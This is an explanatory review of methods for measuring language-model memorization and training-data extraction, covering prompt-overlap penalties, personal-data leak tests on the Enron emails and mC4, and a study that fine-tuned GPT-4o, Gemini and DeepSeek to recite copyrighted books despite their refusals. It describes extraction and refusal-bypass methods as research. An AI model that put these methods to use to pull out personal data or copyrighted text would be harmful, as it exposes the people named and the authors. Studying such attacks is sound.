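### A penalty for reused tokens

Cooper and colleagues suggest making the prompt's length count for more when it reuses words from the target:

penalized ratio = (target length) / (prompt length + λ × reused tokens)

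Here λ ≥ 0 is the penalty for each reused token, and λ = 0 gives the original ratio. With λ = 1, a single reused token lowers Brunson's ratio to 23/(22 + 1) = 1, so the quotation fails because the ratio must be above 1. Gretzky's prompt reuses no tokens, so its ratio stays at 17/14, or about 1.21.

The result depends on λ and on how the researcher counts overlap. The table compares counting one reused token in Brunson's prompt with counting all eight words listed above, treating each word as one token.

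| Quotation and reused tokens | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky, 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Brunson, 1 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Brunson, 8 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Cooper and colleagues offer the penalty as an observation and have not validated it. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to choose λ and decide whether to count common words such as "the", which a prompt might contain by accident. They would also have to repeat the search, because a slightly longer prompt with no reused words could have a higher penalized ratio than the shortest prompt.

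The penalty also does little to stop predictable text from passing. If each prompt token counts at most once, setting λ = 1 cuts the ratio by no more than half, so a prompt like "count from 1 to 1000" would still pass easily.

A prompt can also supply information about the target without repeating any of its words. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for tests of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Other researchers had found a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test to nearly 55%. Each token is a choice among about 32,000, or 15 bits, so the prefix could hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions, with four options each, takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix was therefore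 long enough to encode those answers, although this doesn't show that it did.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimized a prefix on that model. When they added the prefix to the original model's prompts, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the search for the prefix used only seven questions, so the prefix may just have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions.

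By the same arithmetic, a 22-token prompt can hold about 330 bits. If a fluent model can encode ordinary English at around 4 bits per token (an illustrative figure), an unseen 23-token sentence needs only about 92 bits. A prompt could therefore in principle specify the sentence without containing any of its words, though a search may never find such a prompt. Feng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original compression ratio, still consider the ratio useful for evaluating unlearning. They generally advise putting as little information as possible into the model during a test.

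### *Alpaca against Vicuna*

Another approach is to penalize overlap during the search itself. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, used one language model to write prompts that make another reproduce its training data. The prompts are ordinary questions and instructions, and they can be long. Each training passage has an opening, which makes up a third of it, and a target, which is the rest. The search keeps the prompt with the highest value of

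α × ROUGE-L(output, target) − (1 − α) × ROUGE-L(prompt, target)

The first term rewards an output that resembles the target, and the second penalizes a prompt that resembles it. Kassem and colleagues added the second term to discourage prompts that contain the word "repeat" followed by the answer.

Whether it does so depends on α. If a prompt contains the whole target and the model repeats it, ROUGE-L is about 1 in both terms, so the prompt's value is about 2α − 1. At α = 0.4, which Kassem and colleagues used for 200-token passages of code, that is −0.2, and almost any prompt that doesn't copy the target scores higher. At α = 0.6, which they used for 500-token passages of code, repetition would score 0.2. The prompts they found for the model Tulu-7B at that length had an average ROUGE-L of 0.363 for the output and 0.129 for the prompt, which gives a value of only 0.17, so the penalty alone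 would not have prevented copying in this case.

As a second safeguard, Kassem and colleagues measured whether their prompts overlapped with the target more than the passage's own opening did. The opening's overlap is the limit, and the opening is also the prompt in tests of discoverable memorization. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Tulu-7B, averaged over passages of 200, 300 and 500 tokens.

| Source of passages | Output, opening as prompt | Output, optimized prompt | Overlap of opening with target | Overlap of optimized prompt with target |
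|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.274 | 0.359 | 0.124 | 0.104 |
| ArXiv papers | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 0.170 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| C4 web pages | 0.137 | 0.210 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Books | 0.172 | 0.233 | 0.093 | 0.079 |

The optimized prompts elicited more of the target than the openings did, while sharing slightly less text with it. Kassem and colleagues report that, across the instruction-tuned models, the optimized prompts produced outputs that overlapped 23.7% more with training data. The limit on prompt overlap holds for these averages but not for every group of passages. For 500-token passages of code, the optimized prompts' overlap with the target was 0.129, slightly above the openings' 0.124.

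A prompt with a low ROUGE-L can still contain substantial hints. If a 60-word prompt contains ten words of a 134-word target in the right order, its ROUGE-L is 20/194, or 0.10, a typical score in the table. Those ten words could be the names of all the main characters. Adding more target words in a different order might not raise the score.

The published examples contain such hints. One optimized prompt asks about a piece of database software and lists six names from its code, including `GetPrimaryKeysOperation` and `HiveSession`. The prompt's overlap score is only 0.075, and its output scores 0.490. The names can't fully explain that output score, because the initial prompt contained the same names and had the same overlap score, but its output scored only 0.096.

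Kassem and colleagues found similar results when they wrote the initial prompts from the passage's opening, without the target. This is good evidence against simple copying, but a clear description of the passage's subject might still help a model guess common phrases.

The most informative check by Kassem and colleagues uses BookMIA, a collection of excerpts from books inside and outside the training data. The method got an average ROUGE-L of 23.3 (out of 100) on books in the training data and 16.7 on the others. The difference is consistent with memorization, as they argue, but the score for unseen books is 72% of the score for training books. If the two groups of books are otherwise comparable, the method would find most of this overlap without any memorization. The 23.7% improvement has no such control, so part of it could come from prompts that describe the target better than its opening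 does.

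## Personal data guessed from names and numbers in the prompt

A model can sometimes guess an email address from the owner's name alone. Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "name: Odalys Fernworth, email:" and it answers "odalys.fernworth@gmail.com". The person and the address are invented, but if the address also occurred in the training data, a string-match grader would report a leak of personal data. Yet the prompt supplied every letter before the @ sign, and Gmail is an obvious guess for the rest, so anyone who knew the name could have guessed the address without a language model.

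### Early tests on the Enron emails

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data includes emails from the energy company Enron. Some prompts contained the text that precedes an email address in the training data, and others contained only the owner's name in a short template.

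The researchers excluded Enron's own addresses because they follow the pattern `first_name.last_name@enron.com`, which a model can easily work out, so including them would have made the test "meaningless". That left 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from other domains. More than half of these addresses still followed some common pattern, so the researchers also counted the correct answers that fit none. When the prompt revealed the domain, they compared the model with a simple program that guesses addresses from the patterns.

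| Prompt | Correct, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Correct and fitting no pattern | Correct, simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens preceding the address | 285 (8.80%) | 42 | – |
| Name in an email header | 40 (1.24%) | 4 | – |
| Name and domain | 381 (11.77%) | 2 | 510 (15.75%) |
| Name and five example addresses from the same domain | 1,200 (37.06%) | 17 | 1,517 (46.85%) |

The 37% in the last row is not evidence of a leak, although it looks the most alarming, because a program with no training data got 47%.

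When the prompt put each name in an email header, below a line reading "Original Message", the model got 1.24% of the addresses right. Without that line, it got none right, although the prompt revealed just as much of each name. Huang and colleagues also tried the header prompt on an equal number of addresses from outside the training data, and accuracy fell to 0.19%, or about 6 correct answers instead of 40. This suggests that the model had memorized most of the 40. The comparison is fair only if the unseen addresses came from equally familiar domains, since the training addresses all came from domains that occurred at least three times.

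Later tests put more personal data into the prompt. In 2023, Kim and colleagues built ProPILE, a tool that, according to *PIG* (2025), uses people's data to create prompt templates. Lukas, Salem and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 further on court cases, emails and reviews of health-care facilities, then tried three attacks (*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, 2023). In *extraction*, the attacker knows nothing about the training data. In *reconstruction*, the attacker has a sentence with a gap, such as "John Doe lives in [MASK], England". In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

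Their attacks recovered up to ten times as much personal data as earlier ones. About 3% of the personal data still leaked from models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of each training record. But the words around a missing detail can help someone guess it, as London would be a fair guess for anyone in England. With a list of 100 candidates, picking at random would succeed 1% of the time.

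### Measuring how much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such tests confuse guesses with memories. They point out that other researchers now edit models' weights to remove the addresses these tests find. If a model only guessed an address, there is no stored copy to remove.

Their method, *cue-resistant memorization*, starts by measuring the cue overlap between the target s and the prompt p:

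c(s, p) = (length of the longest common substring of s and p) / (length of s)

The evaluator first converts both texts to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. For an email address, it drops the ending (such as ".com"), computes the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, and averages the two, weighted by length. For a phone number, it compares only the digits.

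The prompt about Odalys becomes "nameodalysfernworthemail". It contains all 15 letters of "odalysfernworth", so the overlap for that part is 1. The domain "gmail" shares the four letters "mail" with the word "email", so its overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. The whole address therefore has an overlap of

c = (15 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / (15 + 5) = 0.95

If her address were "tealheron52@gmail.com" instead, the part before the @ sign would share at most two characters in a row with the prompt, and the overlap would be (2 + 4)/16, or 0.38.

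The second step is to compute the hit rate for low-overlap targets only:

HR(τ) = (targets with c < τ that the model reproduces) / (all targets with c < τ)

With a threshold τ of 0.5, the evaluator ignores "odalys.fernworth" and keeps "tealheron52". If the model produced the second address from her name, that would be hard to explain without memorization.

### Results in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages. They searched mC4 for names, email addresses and phone numbers, and gathered those of about 48,800 people in 32 languages. In the first test, they prompted the model with the 100 tokens that precede the target in the training data. The model then wrote up to 15 tokens, which counted as a hit if they contained the target.

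| Model size | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Mean overlap, hits | Mean overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion parameters | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million parameters | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
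| 560 million parameters | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The hit rate for email addresses was close to zero at a threshold of 0.5. Many phone hits came from pages that listed a nearly identical number, such as a fax line, just before the target. Suppose the prompt contains the fax number +44 20 7946 0124 and the target is +44 20 7946 0123. The overlap is 11/12, or 0.92, and a model that copies the first eleven digits and picks the last at random will be right one time in ten. Half of the largest model's 118 phone hits were in French, where near-duplicate numbers were especially common.

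Luo and colleagues write that phone hits occur only at high thresholds, but their appendix lists a few exceptions. The largest model completed an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20, a Swedish one with 0.33, and a Belarusian email address with zero. These are among the study's best candidates for real memorization, though the zero may be misleading. The formula compares characters, so a name in Cyrillic script has no overlap with an address that spells the same name in Latin letters.

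In the second test, the prompt gave only the person's name, or the name and one other item, such as a phone number when the target was the email address. Across six templates, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a hit rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 (83%) were Gmail addresses, and on average 95% of the part before the @ sign was already in the prompt. It also produced 12 correct phone numbers. Luo and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the email address in the prompt contained the digits every time.

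The wording of the template may have helped too. When Luo and colleagues replaced templates in each person's own language with English ones, the largest model's email hits rose from 172 to 307, of which 273 were Gmail addresses. They suspect that "mail" in the English word "email" made the model more likely to produce "gmail".

### Addresses from outside the training data

Luo and colleagues repeated both tests on 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every threshold, the hit rate was almost the same as for the training data. This comparison is stronger evidence than the low-overlap hit rate because it also covers addresses like "odalys.fernworth". If the models had memorized many such addresses, they should have done better on the training data.

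Some memorization could still have gone undetected. With samples of this size and a hit rate of about 1%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.18 percentage points between the two groups, which is equivalent to about 90 of the largest model's 527 email hits.

The result also conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, whose model did more than six times as well on training addresses as on unseen ones. Repetition may explain the difference, because models memorize repeated text more readily. The addresses that GPT-Neo recovered from names in email headers appeared 184 times on average in the Enron emails, compared with 26 times for all the addresses tested.

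In an appendix, Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B, a model used in earlier privacy research, on the Enron emails. Given the preceding text, it completed 333 addresses (0.95%). The mean overlap was 0.77 for the addresses it completed and 0.55 for those it missed. Given names, it produced 28 addresses, half of them at public providers such as Hotmail. They take this to confirm their main result. But the gap in overlap is only about half as large as in the multilingual models, and the appendix has no comparison with addresses the model had not seen. The test shows that overlap helps GPT-J too, but it does not show that the model had memorized few of the 333 addresses.

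### Limits of the low-overlap test

Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks of personal data better than memorization does. The evidence mostly supports this for their own models and data, but the low-overlap test alone would not, because it also discards addresses that a model did memorize. If Odalys's address appeared in ten thousand training documents, the model would very likely have memorized it, but the test would still discard it because it resembles her name. A hit rate near zero therefore shows only that the models rarely memorized addresses unlike their owners' names.

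Even before any correction, the largest model reproduced only about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers, so a fall to nearly zero is a small change in absolute terms.

The models are small and several years old. With 200 tokens of preceding text, GPT-Neo's correct answers rose from 36 at 125 million parameters to 285 at 2.7 billion. Larger models memorize more but also guess better, so it is hard to predict from these results how much a current model would leak.

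Luo and colleagues also asked the models for personal data without naming anyone, using prompts such as "Please list some personal email addresses." The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of the addresses and 0.3% of the numbers it generated. They call this negligible. Since the prompts for phone numbers supplied at most a country code, the model can't have copied the numbers from them. But a model that writes hundreds of thousands of plausible phone numbers will produce some real ones by chance, and without a control nobody can tell how many of the 2,074 were memorized.

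### Estimating how likely the answer was anyway

Instead of discarding easy targets, an evaluator can estimate how well a model would have done without the training text in question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, do this by training models with and without it:

mem(x) = (mean accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (mean accuracy on x of models trained without x)

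Accuracy is the share of tokens in a document that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300. A formulaic news item about stock options scored 0.04, while an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65.

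This measure handles guessable addresses well. If models trained with Odalys's record predict 95% of its tokens and the others predict 93%, the score is only 0.02, because both groups can use her name to predict them. But the measure misses memorization of repeated text. If 50 documents contain her address, removing one makes almost no difference, so the score stays low even if the model has memorized the address. Among news documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). This is a serious drawback for personal data, which often recurs across records, as Lukas and colleagues note.

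Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure called contextual memorization. It uses the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better:

contextual score = (L* − L) / L*

L is a model's loss on a string in its training data. L* is the lowest loss that a model trained without the string reaches on it at any point in training. The string counts as memorized once L falls below L*.

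Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained without the string has a loss of 2.0 on it early in training and later reaches a minimum of 1.2 by learning the language in general. If the model trained with the string has an early loss of 1.5, comparing the two models at that point would suggest memorization. But the string does not yet count as contextually memorized, because 1.5 is above the other model's minimum of 1.2.

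Retraining a large model for every string is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues tested OLMo-1B on the prompts for 10,000 strings that Pythia-1B, which has different training data, was thought to have memorized. OLMo equalled or beat Pythia's accuracy on 38.52% of the strings and reached at least 90% accuracy on 52.39%. They conclude that such strings are predictable from context. Many clearly are, including "lorem ipsum" repeated dozens of times, which a model can continue just by copying its prompt.

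Other strings in the list are not guessable from the prompt. One contains a cryptographic hash from a common web script, which no model could work out from context. Another is a software licence header with a developer's name and Gmail address. Both datasets contain web text, so both models may have memorized the same widely copied strings. The 38.52% figure therefore probably overstates how many strings OLMo could predict without having memorized them.

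A cheaper alternative needs only the model under test. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training passage into a prefix p and a suffix s. The passage counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m

P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix, and the second requires the suffix to be much more likely there than elsewhere. To estimate P(s), Tiwari and colleagues average the suffix's probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They set n to the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio correlated fairly well with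 counterfactual memorization (0.71).

| Measure | Basis of comparison | Share of apparent memorization removed | Allows for a name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-resistant (Luo and colleagues) | Only targets that share little text with the prompt | Nearly all email hits, at a threshold of 0.5 | Yes, by discarding the target |
| Counterfactual (Zhang and colleagues) | Models trained with and without the text | No comparable figure | Yes |
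| Contextual (Ghosh and colleagues) | A second model, as a substitute for retraining | 39% to 52% | Yes |
| Prior-aware (Tiwari and colleagues) | The same suffix after random prefixes | 55% to 90%; about 40% for passages that occur once | No |

The percentages come from different models and texts, so they don't show which measure is most accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that 85% of news documents never scored above 0.2, but that is a share of all the documents, not just those a model appeared to have memorized.

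Prior-aware memorization filters out suffixes that are common everywhere, such as the names of countries and politicians, but not suffixes that echo the prompt. Suppose a model gives "odalys.fernworth@gmail.com" a probability of 0.2 after the name "Odalys Fernworth" and one in a billion after a random prefix. The ratio is 200 million, so the address would easily pass as memorized, although the model may have built it from the prompt. Similarly, the highest-scoring short example that Tiwari and colleagues print has the suffix "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and the text just before it already contains "Sea Zone".

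The comparison has to keep the name in the prompt to account for guesses based on it. Counterfactual memorization does this but requires training many models. A conformal test could do it with far less computation by using the same template for people whose addresses the model has never processed.

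## Copyrighted books prompted with plot summaries

A plot summary contains the characters, the order of events and some of the exact words of the passage it describes, which is much more than a person's name reveals about their email address. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models with such summaries and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper disputes that figure, partly because the grader can count words rearranged from a summary as words memorized from the book.

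Authors and AI companies are fighting in court over whether models store copies of books, so the figure has drawn attention outside research. Liu and colleagues suggest that the outputs "could well substitute for the source works". Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs got in touch, hoping to cite the paper as evidence. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a revised version adds some of the evidence Cooper had found missing.

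### Expanding summaries into prose

The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, normally refuse to recite long stretches of copyrighted books. Liu and colleagues got past this by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of new examples. They cut books into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words, with instructions to mention the characters and keep the original sentence order. Each training example contained a summary, an author's name and a target length, with the excerpt as the correct answer. The models learned to expand a summary into a full passage in the author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might.

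The team tested the fine-tuned models on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, the models were fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they were fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami. A model can't learn the wording of *Twilight* from Murakami's books, so if it reproduces a sentence from *Twilight*, the wording must come from earlier training, the prompt or chance.

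Each model wrote 100 passages for every summary, with random sampling so that the passages differed. The 81 books yielded 24,390 excerpts, so the three models wrote about 7.3 million passages in total.

### Counting and trimming matches

Liu and colleagues score each book with a measure they call book memorization coverage:

coverage = (words of the book inside at least one counted match) / (all words in the book)

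A program compares each passage with the entire book and marks every run of five or more words that occurs in both. It searches the whole book because the models sometimes write text from a different part than the one the summary covers.

The summaries often contain exact phrases from the books, as the team acknowledges, so the program removes the mark from any run of five or more words in a match that also occurs in the prompt. If fewer than five words in a row remain, it drops those too. In an example from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, both the prompt and the match contain "a return to traditional values", so those five words don't count. Finally, the program combines the marks from all the passages the model wrote for the book.

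Suppose an invented novel contains the sentence "The keeper climbed the iron stairs before dawn and lit the lamp with shaking hands." The summary reads "The keeper, unable to sleep, climbed the iron stairs before dawn. His hands were shaking when he lit the lamp." If the model writes the novel's sentence exactly, the match is 15 words long. Trimming removes the six words from "climbed" to "dawn", because the summary contains the same run. "The keeper" is too short to count, but the last seven words still count.

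Those seven words are weak evidence of memorization because the summary already contained "lit the lamp", "shaking" and "hands", so the model only had to add "and" and "with". Trimming can also remove too much, since the model may have remembered the phrase about the stairs.

Liu and colleagues advise against trimming runs shorter than five words, because that would discard most of the outputs. They report each book's coverage only after trimming, so readers can't tell how much of the original overlap the trimming removed.

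Combining 100 passages per excerpt greatly increases coverage. A phrase with a 1% chance of appearing in any one passage has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of 100. High coverage therefore means that most of the book's words appeared somewhere in the combined passages, though each passage may contain little of the book.

### Coverage before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs covered an average of 7.36% of each book, and no passage contained more than 26 consecutive words of the original. After fine-tuning, the three models' outputs covered an average of 35.24% of each of the 30 books whose authors were in the fine-tuning data, and 48.54% of each of the 51 books tested after fine-tuning on Murakami. The headline figure of 85–90% describes the top of the range, where GPT-4o covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9% of *Twilight*, and Gemini covered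 85.1% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*.

The choice of Murakami made little difference. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, the results closely matched those from the Murakami models. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. The team concludes that the models had already memorized the books and that fine-tuning made the memorized text retrievable again.

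### Five words against fifty tokens

Five words are roughly seven tokens, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper objects that coincidence could still reasonably explain matches this short, and that adding up thousands of them doesn't make them better evidence. In a Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues found a high false-positive rate even at ten tokens. They list the plot-summary study among those that overstate extraction by using short sequences or prompts that leak the target.

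Short matches, taken together, could still support a claim, as Cooper accepts, but only if a control shows how many to expect without memorization.

The results for individual books show that coverage is a poor guide to the length of the matches. Cooper counted 24 of 243 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51% but no run longer than 20 words in any single passage. The table compares three of these combinations with three books that the models clearly recited at length.

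| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest run in one passage | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | GPT-4o | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *On Beauty* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0% | 19 words | 0 |

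*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but GPT-4o recited long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book and none of John Grisham's. Anyone who read only the coverage scores would conclude that the model had memorized about half of each book.

Cooper found that, for the last two columns, the released code compares each passage only with the excerpt in its summary, whereas coverage counts matches from anywhere in the book. A model could therefore have recited a longer run from another chapter of *The Client* without affecting those columns.

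### Words that the summary supplied

Cooper's other main objection is that a model can get credit for reassembling words from the summary. Cooper ran the released code on the invented sentence about Frodo and Sam. Most of its eight words came from the summary, but trimming removed none of them, and the code counted all eight as a match.

The published summary of the opening of *Coraline* shows that the same thing could happen with a real book. It mentions "Highland terriers with distinctive names like Hamish, Andrew, and Jock". In the novel, the dogs have "names like Hamish and Andrew and Jock". A model that wrote those seven words would get credit for all of them, although it only had to add one "and" to the words in its prompt. The novel's phrase and the summary share at most three consecutive words.

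Trimming does work on other parts of the same summary. The phrases "Miss Spink and Miss Forcible" and "in the flat below Coraline's" are each five words long and appear in both texts, so neither would count.

Another phrase on the same page of the novel would be much better evidence. The novel describes a fairy ring "made of squidgy brown toadstools which smelled dreadful", while the summary mentions only foul-smelling toadstools. A model that produced those eight words would probably be remembering them, since few writers would choose "squidgy" by chance. Coverage gives this phrase and the list of dogs almost equal weight.

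According to Cooper, the code also included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail, which the paper doesn't mention. This may have led GPT-4o to stay closer to its prompts. The code for Gemini and DeepSeek appears to lack this instruction, which makes the three models harder to compare.

Cooper also objects that the team never ran the procedure on books the models could not have memorized. All 81 test books were published before the models' training cutoffs.

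### How long the matches were

Cooper had complained that the paper didn't break down matches by length. The revised version does, assigning each covered word to the longest run that covers it, so a word in both a six-word run and a 60-word run counts toward the 60-word run. The columns for the share of a book are approximate because they are these percentages multiplied by the average coverage.

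| Longest run covering the word | Share of coverage, Murakami models | Share of an average book | Share of coverage, same-author models | Share of an average book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% | 89.8% | 32% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

In the table, more than three-quarters of the average book's coverage comes from runs of five to nine words, which are the matches that Cooper questions. This suggests that the coverage comes mostly from short generic matches, although Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence against this. The usual minimum of 37 words falls inside the 20–49 group, so applying it would reduce the Murakami models' average coverage from 48.5% to between 3% and 6%.

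A few books differ greatly from the average. Runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's passages cover 68.9% of *Coraline*. The figure is 43.6% for both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and for *Sapiens* it is 41.6% with Gemini and 24.1% with GPT-4o. Coincidence or reassembly cannot plausibly explain these results.

### Whether closer summaries led to longer matches

If the summaries were supplying the matches, one might expect summaries that more closely resemble their excerpts to produce more of them. Liu and colleagues tested a related question in the revised paper. For each of the 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found the longest run that any of the 100 passages shared with the book. They then calculated how strongly the length of that run correlated with four measures of similarity between summary and excerpt.

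| Measure of similarity | Average | Correlation with longest match |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.188 | +0.068 |
| Share of the excerpt's content words in the summary | 0.196 | +0.082 |
| Share of the excerpt's proper nouns in the summary | 0.574 | −0.024 |
| Similarity of meaning, as scored by a small language model | 0.663 | +0.057 |

All four correlations are close to zero. Even the strongest, 0.082, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that the long matches don't come from the summaries.

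A correlation based on the longest match is much weaker evidence about short matches than about long ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed summary leads to forty matches of five to nine words, and a vague summary leads to five. If the longest match is nine words in both cases, the test would find no difference between them, although the detailed summary produced eight times as many matches. Excerpts that a model recited at length also dominate the calculation, since a match of 400 words influences a correlation far more than a match of eight.

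The summaries also varied little in how much they revealed. GPT-4o wrote all of them with the same instructions and relative length, and ROUGE-L scores had a standard deviation of only 0.048. If every summary supplies enough names and events for a model to assemble short matches, small differences between summaries would have little effect. A better test would correlate similarity with the number of short matches left after trimming, or compare these summaries with much shorter ones.

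On average, a summary contained about a fifth of the excerpt's content words and more than half of its proper nouns (see table), so the models could reuse many of the excerpt's words from the prompt.

### Passages written for a different book

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They paired each of the 30 books from the same-author tests with three unrelated books and compared the two books in each pair directly. The average coverage was 0.90%.

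They then compared each book with the passages that the fine-tuned models had written for the unrelated book. For example, they might check how much of *Atonement* appeared in passages meant to reproduce *Pachinko*. Average coverage rose to 11.10%, with a standard deviation of 4.41 percentage points. The increase makes sense because 100 passages per excerpt contain about a hundred times as much text as a single book, which gives common phrases many more chances to match.

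The team takes both results as confirmation that its scores reflect memorization, since average coverage in the main tests was 35% and 49%. The comparison rules out stock phrases as the only source of the scores. But 11.10% is almost a third of the 35.24% the models averaged on these 30 books, so chance matches make up a substantial part of the total.

This control can't measure reassembly. A model that writes a passage for *Pachinko* has a summary of *Pachinko* in its prompt, with none of the characters or events of *Atonement*, so it can't rebuild sentences from *Atonement* out of the prompt's words. A control that included this effect would give a summary of the right passage to a model that has never processed the book. Coverage would probably be higher than 11% in that control, but nobody has measured it.

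The result also casts doubt on the unmodified GPT-4o as a baseline. On the same 30 books, it averaged only about 7%, even with the correct summaries. The fine-tuned models did better than that with summaries of the *wrong* book, probably because they write like novelists, whereas the unmodified GPT-4o writes in a florid style that few novels share. In its version of *Coraline*, the old house "wears its history like a cloak". Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning multiplied coverage by five or ten, but some of that increase reflects the change in style.

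### Fine-tuning on synthetic stories

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to expand summaries of 5,736 machine-written stories, which they attributed to an invented author named Joann Barrera. They then tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. If learning to expand summaries were enough to produce high coverage, these models should have done as well as the ones trained on Murakami.

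| Model | Fine-tuning data | Coverage | Longest run in one passage | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 6.3% | 18 words | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 words | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 words | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 words | 11 |
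| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 words | 142 |

The models trained on Murakami did far better, especially in the number of long runs. This supports the claim that training on real books brings out much more memorized text than training on synthetic stories does.

Cooper's objection concerns the 19.4% score. An earlier version of the paper described the synthetic results as "near-zero extraction", but elsewhere the paper treats a similar score on the same measure as memorization. GPT-4o covered 19.6% of Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* after fine-tuning on his other books, and the paper presents this as a fourfold increase in memorization. The revised version drops "near-zero" but still calls the gain in coverage marginal, although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* tripled.

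Fine-tuning tripled coverage in GPT-4o's passages, but the longest run stayed at 18 words, so there was no sign of longer recall. Some of the additional matches may be fragments of memory, but others may occur because the model became better at following a summary closely.

The 19.4% also doesn't measure how much of the 72.3% came from the prompts. As Cooper points out, training on real literature might make a model better at turning a detailed summary back into the kind of sentence a novelist would write. A model trained on Murakami could then reproduce more of the book's phrases than one trained on simple synthetic stories, even without remembering more of the book. The experiment also used a book that was probably in the models' earlier training data, so it can't give a false-positive rate.

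### The long passages

The paper's strongest evidence, which doesn't depend on coverage, is that DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect in *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The summary in the prompt mentions a paper bag, a cold shower and several literary characters. The model's passage also includes the playing fields of Eton, Napoleon, a course in cricket and the brand of the paper bag, which are in the essay but not in the summary.

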